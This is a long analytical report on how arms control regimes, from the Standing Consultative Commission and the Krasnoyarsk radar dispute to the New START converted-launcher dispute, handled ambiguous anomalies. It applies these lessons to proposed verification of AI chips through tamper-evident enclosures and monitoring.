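# Consultation and clarification procedures for ambiguous anomalies: arms control practice and AI chip agreements

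## What a clarification procedure does and how its steps are built

Verified agreements between states, from nuclear arms treaties to the ban on chemical weapons, usually include a procedure for clarifying ambiguous findings. If a count comes out wrong or a sensor goes off for no known reason, the parties need an agreed way to find the cause before anyone alleges cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission for this purpose in 1972. The agreements that researchers now propose on the use of advanced AI chips would need such a procedure too.

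Suppose such an agreement covers a data centre with several thousand chips, each in a sealed enclosure with sensors in its walls. One unit from a new shipment sends a tamper flag, which is a signal from a chip, its enclosure or an inspection that something may have interfered with a safeguard. Somebody may have opened the enclosure to switch off the monitoring, the backup battery may have died, or a driver may have dropped the crate and cracked a sensor. The verifier, the state or body that checks whether a party complies, cannot tell from the signal alone which of these happened.

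Some devices already on sale have this problem. Hardware security modules are tamper-protected cards and boxes that store cryptographic keys. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manufacturer's manual, lists abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage, a low battery and a failed sensor as triggers for one module's alarm. The module treats all four as a possible attempt to compromise it, so it erases its unprotected secrets, enters an error state and blinks a code. Thales' *Security in Operation* describes another card that records both overheating and an opened chassis as tamper events and locks after either. Ordinary maintenance can also set off the alarm. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a technician who cuts the mains power to change a fan tray has one hour to fit the new one before risking a tamper event. The dropped crate is a less certain explanation, since movement and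 vibration do not trigger Entrust's Connect model.

Designs for AI chips are similar. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall whose electrical properties change when something breaks it. It also proposes sensors for heat, voltage glitches and lasers, and a battery that keeps the mesh and sensors running when outside power fails. Each chip could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and someone would investigate any chip that missed one. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that chips log when they power on and off and that owners explain the off periods at inspection. A missed signal or an unexplained gap in a log raises much the same question as the tamper flag.

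### Two kinds of error

The verifier can mistake an accident for cheating, which raises a false alarm, or mistake cheating for an accident and miss a violation.

Under Entrust's manual, the operator may restart the module if they find a harmless cause. If nobody can find the cause, the operator must treat the module as compromised and either destroy it or return it for destruction. This rule is sensible for a bank, which loses only a module. Between states, treating every unexplained fault as a compromise would amount to an accusation. A chip agreement could still require a chip with an unexplained fault to be taken out of service, without yet drawing any conclusion about its owner.

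Most alarms will probably have innocent causes. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an older technical report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, starts from the observation that anomalies and discrepancies normally do. Inspectors also depend on the states they inspect for access, and a state that has just answered a groundless charge has less reason to grant it again. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this risk by putting the accuser under review too. Under *Article IX. Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the council that reviews an inspection made on one state's suspicion must also consider whether that state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

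Failing to raise ambiguous anomalies is also risky, because a party could commit several ambiguous violations that together make up a significant one, a case considered in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Sampling increases this risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slips *n* compromised chips into production and inspectors test a share *p* of the output, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 compromised chips and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63%. If inspectors caught any, they would most likely catch only one or two, and dismissing those as factory faults would discard the only evidence of the rest.

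Better detectors reduce both errors but do not end the need for explanations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether a verifier can spot hidden AI training from the electric current a chip draws. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive time windows look suspicious. With a complete reference for the chip's normal activity, it caught all 188 training episodes in a test day across a range of sensitivity settings. It raised no false alarms during text generation and at most four while the chip was idle, so at some settings somebody would still have to explain an alarm.

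A verifier needs options between ignoring an anomaly and alleging a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) outlines some for exported chips. A cheap remote check, which infers a chip's location from how fast it responds to known servers, runs continuously. An anomaly triggers a video inspection or a visit, and enforcement begins only after a follow-up investigation confirms a violation. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of steps like these, each more intrusive or more public than the last.

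### Anomaly, ambiguous situation, violation, finding

The current edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) grades its terms. Anything that needs clarification or follow-up is first a "safeguards implementation issue". A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency within a facility operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports, what inspectors observed or what surveillance equipment recorded. If nobody can trace the discrepancy to an innocent cause or otherwise explain it, the agency may conclude that declared nuclear material is missing.

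"Anomaly" is a more serious term in the glossary. It means "an unusual observable condition which might result from diversion of nuclear material" or from misuse of safeguarded items, and it also covers any other issue that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Examples include refused access, a significant inventory difference and evidence of tampering with the agency's own equipment. The last of these is the nuclear counterpart of the chip's tamper flag, and it counts as a possible anomaly from the start.

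The glossary has no legal status, and its terms fit nuclear accounting better than they fit missiles or chips. Broader definitions are more useful for comparing regimes. An anomaly is any observation, whatever its cause, that does not match what a party declared or what the rules lead one to expect. A situation is ambiguous when the known facts fit both compliance and violation. The flagged chip's situation is ambiguous until someone opens the log and tests the battery.

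A violation is a breach of an obligation, whether or not anyone knows of it. A non-compliance finding is a formal conclusion by the authorized body that a party has broken its obligations. Any of the four can occur without the others. A skilful violation may produce no anomaly, a dead battery produces an anomaly without a violation, and a council can get its finding wrong. Sometimes the two sides agree on every fact but disagree about the rule, such as whether an owner must report moving a chip to the building next door, and more inspection will not settle that disagreement.

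### The regimes

A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties to an agreement meet to settle questions about carrying it out. The Standing Consultative Commission did this for the 1972 agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and long-range missile launchers. It has had no treaty to serve since the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002.

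New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and had its own commission. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant marked six months without it in August in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), no talks on a successor are under way, and the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in November only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

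The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, allows its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States withdrew in November 2020. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, published that month, Krepon (2020) presented a legal scholar's analysis of whether a president could withdraw alone and how the country might rejoin. Russia left in 2021. The treaty continues among the remaining parties, most of them European.

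Nearly every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997. Members can ask one another for explanations. A member that suspects another of non-compliance can also demand a "challenge inspection", which can take place anywhere at short notice.

IAEA safeguards check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. A state may also accept an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model, which provides for complementary access. This allows inspectors to visit places beyond routine inspection, including to resolve a question or inconsistency. Both safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols are in force.

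No such regime exists for AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald write that international AI agreements may become necessary, and they see export controls as a place to try out the checks.

### Seven parts of a procedure

Most of these procedures centre on a clarification request, a formal question to a party about an anomaly, usually with a deadline for the answer. Seven things determine how the request works in practice, and Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates most of them.

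1. What triggers it. The Convention sets the bar low: any situation that "may be considered ambiguous" will do, as will a concern about possible non-compliance. A chip agreement would have to say whether one missed "all OK" signal is enough.

2. Who may ask. Any member state can, either directly or through the Executive Council, the smaller body that runs the treaty between full meetings. Under IAEA safeguards the inspectorate itself does the asking, which spares states from having to accuse a neighbour.

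3. How long the other side has. The answer is due within ten days. The Council is on a clock as well, with 24 hours to pass the question on and 24 hours to pass the answer back. Access can move faster than paper: the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access, and as little as two hours, or in exceptional cases less, when its inspectors are already visiting the site.

4. What evidence each side owes. The answering state must supply enough information to meet the concern, and must explain how the information resolves it. A state that wants a challenge inspection has to hand over all appropriate information behind its suspicion.

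5. Who decides whether to escalate. In the Convention this is largely the asking state, which may call the answer inadequate and require the Council to go back for more. A commission that acts only by consensus gives the questioned state a veto over the next step.

6. What nobody may conclude before hearing an answer. The Convention confines a challenge inspection to determining facts, and the Council considers whether non-compliance occurred only once it has the inspectors' report. The IAEA likewise sends a state the results of an inspection, usually within 60 days, as a preliminary statement, because its evaluation may not be finished.

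7. How a case closes. It may end with an accepted explanation, a repair, a new rule or a non-compliance finding. If a concern is still open 60 days after the request reached the Council, the asking state can seek a special session of the full membership. For the happier outcome Article IX has no step at all: an asking state that accepts the clarification just stops asking, and nobody has to declare the matter resolved.

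### National technical means and managed access

National technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors for checking another state's compliance, also affect what anyone can learn from an answer. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), some US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties relied only on satellites and presumably spies, while others added declarations and on-site inspections. Satellites are a natural source of anomalies because states can observe from orbit without permission. But a precise question shows the other side how good the cameras are, so the asking state may prefer a vague one. Satellites can help find an undeclared data centre, but they cannot detect a cracked sensor, so a tamper flag calls for data from the chip or an in-person inspection.

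That person may see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Managed access protects these through agreed limits on the access, such as shrouds over equipment. In the IAEA's version, the state can ask for limits to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons, but inspectors must still be able to resolve the question they came to resolve. In a data centre, the owner might blank the screens and cover the neighbouring racks while an inspector examines one enclosure.

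It is uncertain how much that inspector would learn. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that physical inspections can only be so thorough, and recommends enclosures that show obvious, hard-to-hide marks if someone tampers with them. Inspectors also have to know that they are looking at the right machine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which dummy servers with serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that inspectors should check the labels for tampering and physically probe the hardware to see that it works. The visit would fail in its purpose if a shroud covered the labels or the hardware.

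## The US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, 1972 to 1991

The Standing Consultative Commission was based on two 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side monitored the other's compliance with its own satellites and radars, without inspectors on the ground, and could raise anything it did not understand at the commission in Geneva.

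### Mandate and working methods

Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the commission would consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without calling it a breach. Each side would also supply, "on a voluntary basis", whatever information it thought necessary to reassure the other. The article sets no deadline for answering a question and does not require an answer. The commission had no power to inspect sites or find a side non-compliant, so a question stayed open until the side that asked it accepted the answer or gave up.

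A December 1972 memorandum required at least two sessions a year, plus an extra one whenever either commissioner asked for it with reasonable notice. The commission's regulations, reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), let the commissioners write to each other between sessions and set up working groups. The regulations also required the commission to meet in private and to publish nothing about its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed.

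The delegations included diplomats, officers and technical specialists. The first Soviet commissioner was a general, and his deputy was an ambassador. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had worked on foreign missiles and space programmes at the CIA for fourteen years. An intelligence officer on the US delegation advised on wording questions so that they did not reveal how the United States had obtained its information.

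Much of the sorting took place in Washington, where an interagency group reviewed the intelligence and the president decided what to raise in Geneva. In 1975, for instance, analysts looked into reports that Soviet lasers were blinding American satellites and traced the events to fires along broken gas pipelines. The United States never asked the Soviet side about them.

Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance took up only a small fraction of the commission's time. The commission spent most of its time on practical rules, such as what a party had to do to a launcher before it counted as dismantled. When compliance came up, the Soviet side insisted on raising about as many complaints as it received. Graybeal thought the Soviets raised one of these, concerning 177 launchers the United States had abandoned by 1966, partly to keep the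 number of complaints even.

### Three questions from the 1970s

The United States raised its first compliance questions at a special session in early 1975. A 1979 State Department report, printed with the committee's hearing, describes how the main questions ended.

One case concerned silos of an unfamiliar design, which the United States saw under construction at several Soviet launch sites in 1973. The Interim Agreement banned work on additional fixed launchers after 1 July 1972, so missile silos would have been a violation. The Soviet side said that these were hardened launch-control posts. The United States could keep watching the sites, so it did not have to take this on trust. In early 1977, after two years of discussion and more intelligence, it concluded that the answer was true and closed the matter without any change at the sites.

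The Soviet side also complained about silos. From 1973, American crews modernizing Minuteman missile silos worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at any time. The Soviet commissioner said the shelters were deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited if it impeded verification by satellite. The United States replied that they kept the weather out, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977. When the Soviet side said the smaller shelters still impeded verification, the United States stopped using them in May 1979, though it never conceded that it had done anything wrong. The two governments then wrote a ban on such shelters into the SALT II treaty, which never entered into force.

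The most delicate question concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system. During 1973 and 1974 the United States observed signs that this radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise build a missile defence and call it air defence. The tracking could have been part of an attempt to upgrade the SA-5, but it could also have been ordinary measurement at a test range, which the United States had said in 1972 would be allowed. The Soviet side denied any prohibited test and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. The activity stopped soon afterwards. The two sides eventually wrote the rule into the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* on test ranges and the use of air-defence radars there.

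It is unclear how much the commission contributed to ending the tests, which may have stopped because the United States asked about them or because the Soviet engineers had finished. The written rule is better evidence of the commission's usefulness, since it left less room for the same dispute to recur. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years fell into grey areas, and the two governments dealt with them through agreed statements of this kind.

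The commission also handled one breach that nobody disputed. Under procedures it had drawn up in 1974, the Soviet Union had four months to dismantle an old launcher after a submarine carrying its replacement began sea trials. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 launchers. The United States was preparing to ask about this when the Soviet side admitted the delay, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more such submarines to sea until it had finished. The State Department recorded that the Soviet Union kept both promises. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of.

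### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, deep inside the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". This kept either side from building the radar network for a nationwide missile defence, which was the slowest part to build and would take years.

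The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The answer was shrewd because an agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose. The dispute was therefore about the radar's purpose, which a satellite photograph alone could not establish. American analysts concluded from its design that it could not track space launches, according to a leaked government report described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In the commission, the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty.

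By then the matter was public. Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a newspaper column about the radar from 27 July 1983, the month of its discovery. Later that year the US government accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation. The two sides then repeated their positions for years. When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 1986 what the Soviet side had said in the commission, the British government replied that the proceedings were confidential but that the United States had received no satisfactory answer (Hansard, 1986).

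In the same month, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev accepted the American case in an internal note, now in a collection at George Washington University. He wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward across Soviet territory to cover the north-eastern direction of missile attack. He added that the Americans were disputing the "numerous explanations" about space. A Soviet summit brief in the same collection contains a last-resort proposal to dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that a senior Soviet diplomat made much the same offer to reporters.

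The United States wanted the radar dismantled without conditions. After a review of the treaty in Geneva broke up on 31 August 1988, it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood. It also threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds for abandoning the treaty. The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, then took up the case. Nitze and Timbie's September 1988 memo to Shultz, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, specified that both antennas and the buildings that held them had to come down. The power supply and other support structures could stay if what remained did not shorten the time needed to build a forbidden radar there.

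Soviet leaders tried once more to save the site by proposing to turn it into an international space centre. Then, in October 1989, more than six years after the discovery, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Asia Times recounts that he also announced its demolition.

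### Why the commission failed there

The commission relied on the two sides exchanging explanations. In the silo case, further monitoring confirmed the Soviet explanation. The Soviet explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar was false, and the United States could only repeat its question in Geneva, because the commission could not send anyone to look at the radar and had no third party to judge the explanation.

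The remedy was also far more expensive. In earlier cases, either side could use a smaller shelter or switch off a radar during tests without admitting anything. This one required removing two ten-storey buildings, which nobody could do quietly. By the later 1980s the case had become "very much a matter of 'face'", as one ambassador put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*.

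Both governments let other aims affect how they handled the case. The Soviet side wanted a longer commitment to the ABM Treaty in return, while the United States was pursuing a large missile-defence programme. Graybeal had warned in 1979 against tying one compliance question to another, and linking this case to the treaty commitment was a similar mistake on a larger scale. Many officials in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* shows that the US delegation to the 1988 review had instructions to record the US position but to "refrain from entering into negotiations" on the open issues.

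Publicity probably made an admission harder, but an admission seems very unlikely even without it. Katayev's note shows that at least some Soviet officials knew the truth by 1986, and their government kept to the space story in private too. Soviet policy seems to have changed by 1989, when Shevardnadze presented the admission as part of a new practice of acknowledging mistakes.

### Two verdicts on privacy

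Buchheim and Graybeal both credited the private setting with much of the commission's success. Buchheim told the senators that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but did not "take well to it out in the street". Graybeal added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were collapsing. Buchheim wrote that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. Both men had run the US side of the commission, so they were not neutral judges, but the cases of the shelters and the late launchers support their account.

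Critics thought the same privacy let the Soviet Union escape the consequences of violations. Hamm wanted the US government to document and publicize violations and, unless Moscow could refute the evidence, to leave the ABM Treaty. The critics' best example from the 1970s may be the SS-19 missile. In 1972 the United States failed to get Soviet agreement on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so it announced its own. The Soviet Union rejected that definition and deployed the SS-19, which exceeded it. Washington complained in the commission in 1975, but the talks there stopped because the SALT II negotiators were working on the same problem. Those negotiators eventually used the SS-19 to set the upper limit for a light missile. The deployment was not a legal violation, since one side's announcement does not bind the other, but to a sceptic in Congress it looked as if the Soviet Union had broken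 a limit and then had it moved.

Senator Edmund Muskie explained the political difficulty at the 1979 hearing. The public hears a specific charge and then a general assurance that everything has been resolved, and it tends to believe the charge. Graybeal suggested keeping a question private while the two sides discussed it, and then considering whether to publish the result. This seems right for most cases, but it doesn't cover a case like Krasnoyarsk, where the discussion makes no progress. A procedure that keeps open questions private also needs a date after which a government may discuss them publicly.

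### What the INF and START commissions inherited

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles and stationed inspectors at factory gates. Its Special Verification Commission had much the same task as the Standing Consultative Commission, but the questions often came from inspectors on site. According to a history at the Federation of American Scientists, problems passed from the site to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission.

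The route did not always work. In March 1990 American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk wanted to X-ray departing railcars with a new machine to check that they held permitted missiles. Lifflander (2015) recalls that the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready, and that missiles left the plant without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. The governments then sent a joint team of experts to the plant to investigate and recommend a solution, which the older commission had never been able to do at Krasnoyarsk.

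The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which settled a dispute about covers. Inspectors could view the front of a missile to check that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it, but the host put a cover over the warheads first. A roomy cover could hide an extra one. The U.S. Defense Department's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out the solution for one Russian missile:

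1. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated the cover at a missile base, and both sides signed a report of its measurements. It was 229 centimetres long.
2. At each later inspection, the inspectors measure the cover twice before it goes on. The averages must be within five percent of the figures in the report.
3. The Russian escorts thread a wire through the cover's rear frame so that nobody can take it apart, and the inspectors seal the ends. A second sealed cord stays visible during the 15-minute viewing, which shows that the frame is the one they measured.
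4. If the measurements and seals are in order, the inspectors write that they have "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads.

The agreement would take effect 30 days after the first such inspection, which served as a trial, unless the United States reported that its inspectors could not confirm the count and had not resolved the problem on site. The United States had accepted a similar arrangement for its own Trident II missiles after a demonstration in Georgia in 2005, so the burden fell on both sides, and neither had to show the other a bare warhead.

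The parties could close smaller matters with a sentence in the record. In 1995 the US delegation said it was satisfied with Russian assurances that inspectors would no longer have to fly in cargo aircraft without passenger equipment. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty and its consultative commission, told The Moscow Times (2010) that no START dispute became an alleged violation. She said that the two sides had settled the most significant disputes and that the minor ones still open in 2009 "went away when START went out of force".

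## The New START consultative commission and the converted launchers dispute

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, carried over many of the procedures and institutions of the 1991 START treaty, including a consultative commission. Each side had seven years after the treaty took effect to come within three limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, including launchers with no missile in them. If empty launchers hadn't counted, a side could have kept many of them and filled them if it decided to break out of the treaty.

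According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), both sides completed their reductions by the 5 February 2018 deadline. Russia objected to how the United States had made some of its cuts, and the two governments never settled the dispute. The treaty remained in force for years despite this. Its verification ended because Russia refused to admit inspectors in August 2022 and then refused to attend the treaty's consultative commission.

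### How the commission worked

Article XII of the treaty, reprinted in the document collection *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), establishes the Bilateral Consultative Commission in one sentence and leaves the details to Part Six of the Protocol, a longer text that is an integral part of the treaty. The State Department explained these details to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* (2010). The commission could resolve questions about compliance, settle whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon, agree on measures to make the treaty work better, and discuss other issues that either side raised. Its work was confidential. Because it had only two members, either could block a decision.

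The commission had to hold at least two sessions a year, unless both sides agreed otherwise, and to meet whenever either side asked. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), a requested meeting had to take place no later than 45 days after the requested date. The 1972 commission had no such deadline.

The commission could also amend the Protocol without sending the change back for ratification. According to the State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010), these changes could not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations.

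Article VIII requires a party that "determines that its actions may lead to ambiguous situations" to take steps to prevent a misunderstanding, for instance by announcing a deployment in advance. This places the first duty on the party that knows what it is doing, before the other party has to ask. But that party also decides whether its actions are ambiguous, so the article does little about a party that wants to hide something or thinks its conduct is clear.

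### Notifications, inspections and exhibitions

Most questions would have started well below the level of the commission. Every six months each side gave the other a full database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and reported most changes within five days. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifying number. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. Because the two sides declared so much in advance, an anomaly could be quite specific, such as a missile whose number did not match the database.

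Inspectors checked the declarations in person. At a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. Each side could do this up to ten times a year. Other inspections covered stored missiles and equipment that a side had converted or destroyed. Each side also had to hold a demonstration for the other's experts, called an exhibition, whenever it introduced a new type of missile or converted the first launcher or bomber of a type.

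Inspectors and their hosts could refer disagreements upwards in writing. If the leader of the inspection team and the host's escort could not settle a question about someone's conduct during an inspection, either could add a comment to the inspection report. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set up a similar procedure for demonstrations of the equipment that plays back missile flight data, in which any ambiguity left after a demonstration went to the commission.

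The commission's fourth agreement, from September 2012, dealt with an actual tamper flag. Inspectors brought radiation detectors to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear really were, and stored them in tamper-proof containers on the host's territory. If the host could interfere with a detector, its readings would be worthless. The agreement therefore let inspectors seal the containers and check the seals with their own equipment:

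1. The inspecting side names the make and model, which must be on sale to both countries. The host has 30 days to consent, or to refuse and explain why.
2. The inspectors use the equipment only at the point where they enter the country, with an escort present.
3. If a seal shows tampering, the team leader hands the equipment's data to the escort before the team flies home. A copy goes into the inspection report.
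4. The two governments resolve the matter in the commission or by other agreed means.

Both sides thus had the same evidence before either had to say what it thought had happened.

The host had the opposite worry, that a detector might collect more than it should. In 2017 the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed that both sides could seal the carrying cases, and that any detector found able to measure radiation other than neutrons would be declared inoperable and leave the country. A suspect detector could therefore be removed without anyone having to prove that it was meant for spying.

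The commission also settled even more practical matters. The treaty required a missile's identifying number to appear "directly on" its launcher, which was awkward on submarines, where the launcher is a tube in the hull. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013), the two sides accepted a sign on a stand or cone next to the hatch. In 2014 they added a check on the covers that hid the warheads of American Trident II missiles during inspections. The host measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of the figure for that type of cover. The commission resolved these sources of friction while relations between the two governments were getting worse, but neither side had to give up anything of military value in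 any of these cases.

### 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers

A side could reduce its numbers by destroying launchers and bombers or by converting them so that they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 Trident II launch tubes, four on each of its 14 missile submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers. It then stopped counting them toward its total.

Those 97 items equal about 12 percent of the 800 the treaty allowed. If they still counted, any declared total above 703 put the United States over the limit. A bomber that still counted as nuclear would normally have counted toward the other two limits as well, once as a bomber and once as a warhead.

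According to outside accounts, the Americans disabled each submarine tube by removing the gas generator that ejects the missile and bolting the hatch shut. Less is publicly known about the bombers, but their conversion probably involved the connection through which the crew arms a nuclear weapon.

In February 2018, when Russia announced that it had met its limits, it said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons. It also complained about four silos that the United States called "training silos" and did not declare. The treaty counted only full-scale training launchers, and the United States maintained that these silos could not launch anything. This was a much smaller complaint, and a visit could probably have settled it.

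The United States replied that the treaty did not require the conversion of tubes and bombers to be irreversible. Bugos reports that the State Department also said repeatedly that it had held exhibitions of the converted tubes and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. This did not satisfy Russia, because an inspector who sees a bolted hatch learns little about how soon someone could unbolt it. In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered a joint statement that would set out their disagreement without resolving it, but they did not adopt one.

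Russia's language became harsher over the following years. In early 2018 it said the issue was of fundamental significance. Within months a senior Russian diplomat made American compliance a condition for discussing an extension of the treaty. By February 2023 the Foreign Ministry was accusing the United States of a "material breach". Three years later, the day after the treaty expired, the Russian delegation told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the claim was still unresolved.

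### Whether Russia had a point

There is a fair argument that the converted tubes still counted as launchers. The Protocol required a conversion to make the launcher incapable of launching its missile, using procedures whose results the other side could confirm. If the United States could restore a tube by installing a new gas generator and unbolting a hatch, the tube looks a lot like an empty launcher, which the limit of 800 existed to restrain. The United States does not seem to have disputed that it could reverse the work, although this might have taken some effort.

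The text of the Protocol gives more support to the American side, because it required less drastic changes for conversion than for elimination. To eliminate a bomber, a side had to cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, and the cut could not be at an assembly joint, where the pieces could be bolted back together. To convert a submarine launch tube, a side needed only to make the tube too small for any missile, remove launch equipment, or develop its own procedure.

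The Protocol also kept converted submarine tubes open to inspection for the life of the treaty. Inspectors at a bomber base could look at converted bombers to confirm that nobody had converted them back. The negotiators would hardly have needed these checks if they had expected conversions to be permanent.

The meaning of "confirm" is less clear. The converting side had to hold an exhibition, but the treaty did not require that it convince the other side. If one side developed a new procedure, the other could question it in the commission and ask for a demonstration. According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the first side could keep using the procedure in the meantime. A side with doubts could object, but it could not stop the other from changing its own count.

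On balance, the United States probably kept to the letter of the treaty, but Russia was right that the result was weaker than it should have been. The American answer that Russia could always inspect depended on inspections, which stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. After the treaty expired, the United States told the Conference on Disarmament that it "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" and that the president could now decide to use it. The statement did not mention the converted tubes, but this is the kind of reserve that Russia had been complaining about.

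Russia was partly responsible for the loose rules. It had reportedly complained about the cost of converting and eliminating weapons under START, and the negotiators of the new treaty kept the procedures simple and cheap. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it required an annual report listing any conversion procedures that remained ambiguous after a demonstration, but the requirement covered only Russian demonstrations.

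The two sides more or less agreed about the condition of the tubes but disagreed about what the rule required, so more inspections would not have ended the dispute. They could have ended it by agreeing on a permanent alteration to the tubes, or on a clearer definition of "incapable" with a test that both accepted. It is doubtful that the commission had the authority to adopt such a definition, because putting 97 launchers and bombers back into the count would surely have affected substantive obligations, which the commission could not change.

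### How the meetings stopped

In March 2020 the two sides paused inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the treaty otherwise remained in operation. In February 2021 they extended it for five years, and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken noted that the United States had found Russia in compliance every year since 2011. Russia accepted the extension without changes to the text, so it evidently did not consider the converted launchers a reason to let the treaty expire.

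Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. The United States suspended its wider talks with Russia on nuclear stability but kept discussing how to restart inspections, and from June 2022 it said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors. In August it gave notice of an inspection in Russia. On 8 August Russia responded by exempting all its treaty facilities from inspection, under a clause meant for exceptional cases.

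The Russian Foreign Ministry gave practical reasons for the exemption, which it described as temporary. Sanctions had closed the airspace of American allies to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, countries along the route had tightened their visa rules, and the United States was recording more than 120,000 new COVID cases a day. American inspectors faced no comparable obstacles, so Russia said it was losing its equal right to conduct inspections. The United States replied that the Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and viable routes for their aircraft, and could also take commercial flights.

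The commission was good at handling this sort of problem. The two sides scheduled a session in Egypt for November 2022, the first in a year, with inspections on the agenda. Russian officials called it off at the last minute, saying the order came from the highest "political level". They did not reschedule it within the 45 days.

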